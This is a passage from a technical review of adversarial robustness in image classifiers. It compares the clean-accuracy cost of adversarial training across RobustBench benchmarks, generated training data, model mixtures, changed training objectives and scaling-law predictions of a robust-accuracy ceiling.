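The size of the gap depends on which ordinary model is the reference. The strictest reference is the best ordinary model published for the dataset, which scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Using the best model available when each robust one appeared gives almost the same result, because the record holders date from 2022 or earlier. The median published model is an easier reference. But robust networks often have weaker architectures than these ordinary models, so part of the gap comes from architecture rather than adversarial training. Bunzel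 therefore also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, or of a similar architecture if there was no figure for the same one.

| Benchmark and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Points below best ordinary model | Points below median ordinary model | Points below matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
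| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Only 90 of the 184 matches are exact, and the stand-ins can distort the result. For WideResNet-70-16, a large network common in robustness research, the stand-in is the smaller WideResNet-40-8. On CIFAR-10 this probably understates the loss in clean accuracy, and it would explain why three robust WideResNet-70-16 networks trained against l2 attacks appear to beat their reference. The best of them scored 95.7% on clean images, compared with 95.3% for the smaller ordinary network.

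On CIFAR-100, the stand-in's accuracy appears to be wrong. Bunzel lists the leading model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its stand-in, an ordinary WideResNet-40-8. The stand-in would then score 95.34%, which is exactly its score on CIFAR-10, while the reference accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 is only 80.75%. The mean gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large, and the exact matches are a better guide, although there are only ten.

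Even an exact match doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 benchmark used extra training data. That data would also have helped an ordinary network, as unlabelled images did in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment.

The averages also mix old and new models. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those from 2024. The best ordinary model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period. On CIFAR-10, the mean for robust models rose from 87.0% to 91.4%.

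Across published models, clean and robust accuracy tend to rise together. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 benchmark have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, 6 points above the mean for all 98 models. The trade-off appears when researchers keep the network and the data fixed and change only how strongly they train for robustness.

### The best current results

In RobustBench's spring 2026 standings, the leading CIFAR-10 model under l-infinity attacks is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores for a vision transformer that is not in these standings. The ImageNet leader in Croce and colleagues' model collection is also a transformer, Swin-L.

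| Benchmark | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.2% | 42.7% |
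| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |

On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues' robust transformer has a higher clean accuracy than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in Bunzel's comparison. This doesn't show that robustness no longer lowers clean accuracy, because the transformer's training data included generated images and the WideResNet's did not. The best ordinary model's clean accuracy is still almost 14 points higher than the transformer's.

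RobustBench lowered an older CIFAR-10 record, set with MeanSparse, from 75.28% to 73.10% after a stronger attack. MeanSparse is an add-on that removes small variations in the hidden outputs of an adversarially trained network. Its output is flat over the range it suppresses, so its gradient there is zero, which weakens attacks that follow gradients. The stronger attack replaces the add-on with a smoother function when computing gradients. The corrected score is slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. A second CIFAR-10 network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lowered the score from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below that of the original network.

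Bunzel's tables still use the original MeanSparse scores. This does not affect the gaps in clean accuracy, but it slightly inflates the robust accuracies. Wu and colleagues tested their transformer with AutoAttack, the same attack used for the original MeanSparse scores, so a specialised attack might lower their results too. Their network has no add-on like MeanSparse that blocks gradients, so a large drop is less likely.

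### How the cost grows with the radius

A network trained to resist smaller perturbations loses less clean accuracy. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of five l-infinity radii and tested every network at all five.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
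|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean training) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Adversarial training at a radius of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by only 2 points and raises accuracy under attacks of 2/255 from 9% to 77%. Increasing the training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and adds only 6.5 points of accuracy at the largest attack radius. Hou and Liu tested with 20-step PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give lower robust scores.

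Clean accuracy declines steadily as the radius increases. In the theories where an attack erases weak features, we would expect this if useful features came in many different strengths, because each increase in the radius would remove a few more of them. The patch model has only one weak and one strong feature per class, so it would produce a more abrupt change.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. The same architecture lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100 when trained adversarially at 8/255 instead of on clean images. It lost only 9 on Tiny-ImageNet, but that result is harder to trust. Hou and Liu report 36.8% robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at 8/255, while *Robust Alignment* reports about 22% for ordinary adversarial training with the same architecture, radius and type of attack (PGD).

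Hou and Liu also built a single network that takes the expected radius as an additional input and adjusts its hidden outputs to match. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% under attacks of 8/255, better than the specialised network at the larger radius. However, these two scores come from different settings of the network. Someone who does not know whether an image has been altered must still choose one setting, so the trade-off remains. The method also failed in one case, where a larger version on Tiny-ImageNet scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialised network.

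### More images and larger networks

Generated images have probably narrowed the gap the most. Researchers train a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training set, use it to produce millions of new labelled images, and add these to the adversarial training data. RobustBench lists several results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16.

| Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
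|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million (2021) | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million, better generator (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Other details of training changed between these papers, but Wu and colleagues varied only the mix of images. Their smaller transformer had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under PGD when trained on real images alone. With nine generated images for every real one, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well as this mix.

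These results support the view that limited data causes much of the loss in clean accuracy. They are surprising because the generator learned only from the same 50,000 photographs. A plausible explanation is that a network can memorise 50,000 images and their attacked versions, as in robust overfitting, but 50 million images are much harder to memorise.

With so many images, the weight that TRADES puts on stable outputs also seems to matter less. When Wu and colleagues raised this weight from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, without the gain in robust accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found.

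Larger networks and longer training also help. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer had 94.4% clean and 71.3% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs. A larger transformer trained for the same time scored less than a point higher on each. With five times as much training, the larger one reached 95.8% and 75.0%. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues list ConvNeXt networks of four sizes, all from the same paper. From the smallest to the largest, clean accuracy rises from 72.7% to 77.0% and robust accuracy from 49.5% to 57.7%. Larger networks also do better after ordinary training, so not all of these gains reduce the gap.

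### Mixing two classifiers

Another approach combines a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS (2024) averages their class probabilities after adjusting the robust network's outputs so that its confident answers count for more. A robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. The ordinary network can therefore determine the combined prediction on many clean images where the robust one is unsure, without often changing the robust network's answer on attacked images.

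On CIFAR-100, this mixture has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the leading single network in RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is about 8 points higher, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. On ImageNet, the mixture has 81.5% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 3 points higher than that of the leading single network, and its robust accuracy is about 1 point lower.

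The mixture's drawback is that it has to run two networks on every image. Part of its gain may also come from extra training data, which RobustBench lists for the CIFAR-100 mixture but not for the leading single network. Even so, the result suggests that single robust networks give up more clean accuracy than their level of robustness requires.

### Changed training objectives

Some researchers change the adversarial training objective without changing the network or data. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that attacks on a robust network changed its outputs less when they succeeded than when they failed. Wang and Liu concluded that adversarial training makes the network too insensitive to perturbations of hard images, and that the real problem is a badly placed decision boundary. Their method adds a penalty that encourages the outputs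 to change at a steady rate between the clean image and the attacked one, so an image halfway between the two should produce outputs about halfway between theirs.

A simpler explanation for the measurement is that an image close to the decision boundary needs only a small change in the outputs to be misclassified. Successful attacks could therefore involve smaller changes even if the network had not learned these images too well.

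In a more direct experiment, *Robust Alignment* identifies training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies when attacked at a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly changed robust accuracy and could raise clean accuracy, while weakening it on all the others made the network much less robust. The paper's method therefore uses smaller perturbations for images like these, which lie near the decision boundary. It also adds a penalty that pushes the network's output on a blend of two attacked copies of an image toward the blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies.

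Both papers report results for the same architectures and the same starting methods. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and dataset | Starting method | Wang and Liu | *Robust Alignment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.2% / 48.0% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.2% / 24.9% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.3% / 17.1% | 47.7% / 17.8% | 46.8% / 17.9% |
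| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.1% / 50.7% | 82.6% / 51.0% | 82.8% / 51.7% |

The first three rows start from ordinary adversarial training, and the last starts from a stronger recent method. Both accuracies usually improve, so the starting methods had not reached the limit of what these networks can do. But the gains are at most 2 points, and a ResNet-18 trained on clean images scores about 95% on CIFAR-10, so better objectives have so far closed only a small part of the gap.

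### A predicted ceiling on robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could take robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

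where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, which the researchers measured by how closely their statistics match those of real ones.

The fitted formula predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit. It also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one percentage point above the previous record.

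The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Progress towards that level would be very slow. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching people on the attacked images would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many.

The prediction of slow progress is better supported than the predicted ceiling. A formula that fits well over the measured range can still be wrong when extrapolated a billion times further, and this one assumes that the loss approaches a constant. A second formula gave a similar remaining loss, but it makes the same assumption. All the networks were WideResNets trained with TRADES, so another architecture or method could have a different limit. Wu and colleagues' later result of 75.0% is 15 points below the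 predicted ceiling, too far away to test it.

### Attacked images that people also misclassify

To find out why robust accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and then the originals. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked images right, around 25 points less than on the originals. Assuming people would also correctly classify every attacked image that the network did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

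The match may be partly a coincidence. The participants made mistakes on the original images too, and by a rough calculation, about a third of their errors on the attacked images would have happened without an attack. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only three participants, all from the research team. The attacks targeted the network, so the study does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool people.

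The researchers also counted the attacked images that no longer fit their labels. They used GPT-4 as a fourth judge, and treated an image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the full test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had added visible signs of another class. In the rest, the original object had become too hard to recognise.

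Attacks on robust networks often contain visible shapes, unlike those on ordinary networks. On small, blurry images, a change of 8/255 per colour value can sometimes disguise an object.

Without the 727 invalid images, the best network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, still well below the estimate for people, which rises to 96.5%. This correction somewhat favours the network, since the researchers removed only images it had got wrong. Even so, invalid images explain only a small part of its errors.

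Some of the study's altered images look to people like another class, even though they lie within the perturbation radius of the original photograph. No classifier can agree with people on such an image and also keep its original label. This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a perfect robust classifier, which they based on distances between existing photographs.

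Invalid images may also contribute to the loss of clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training can also produce them. A network would then have to learn to call an image a horse even when it looks like a deer, which could make it worse at recognising real deer.
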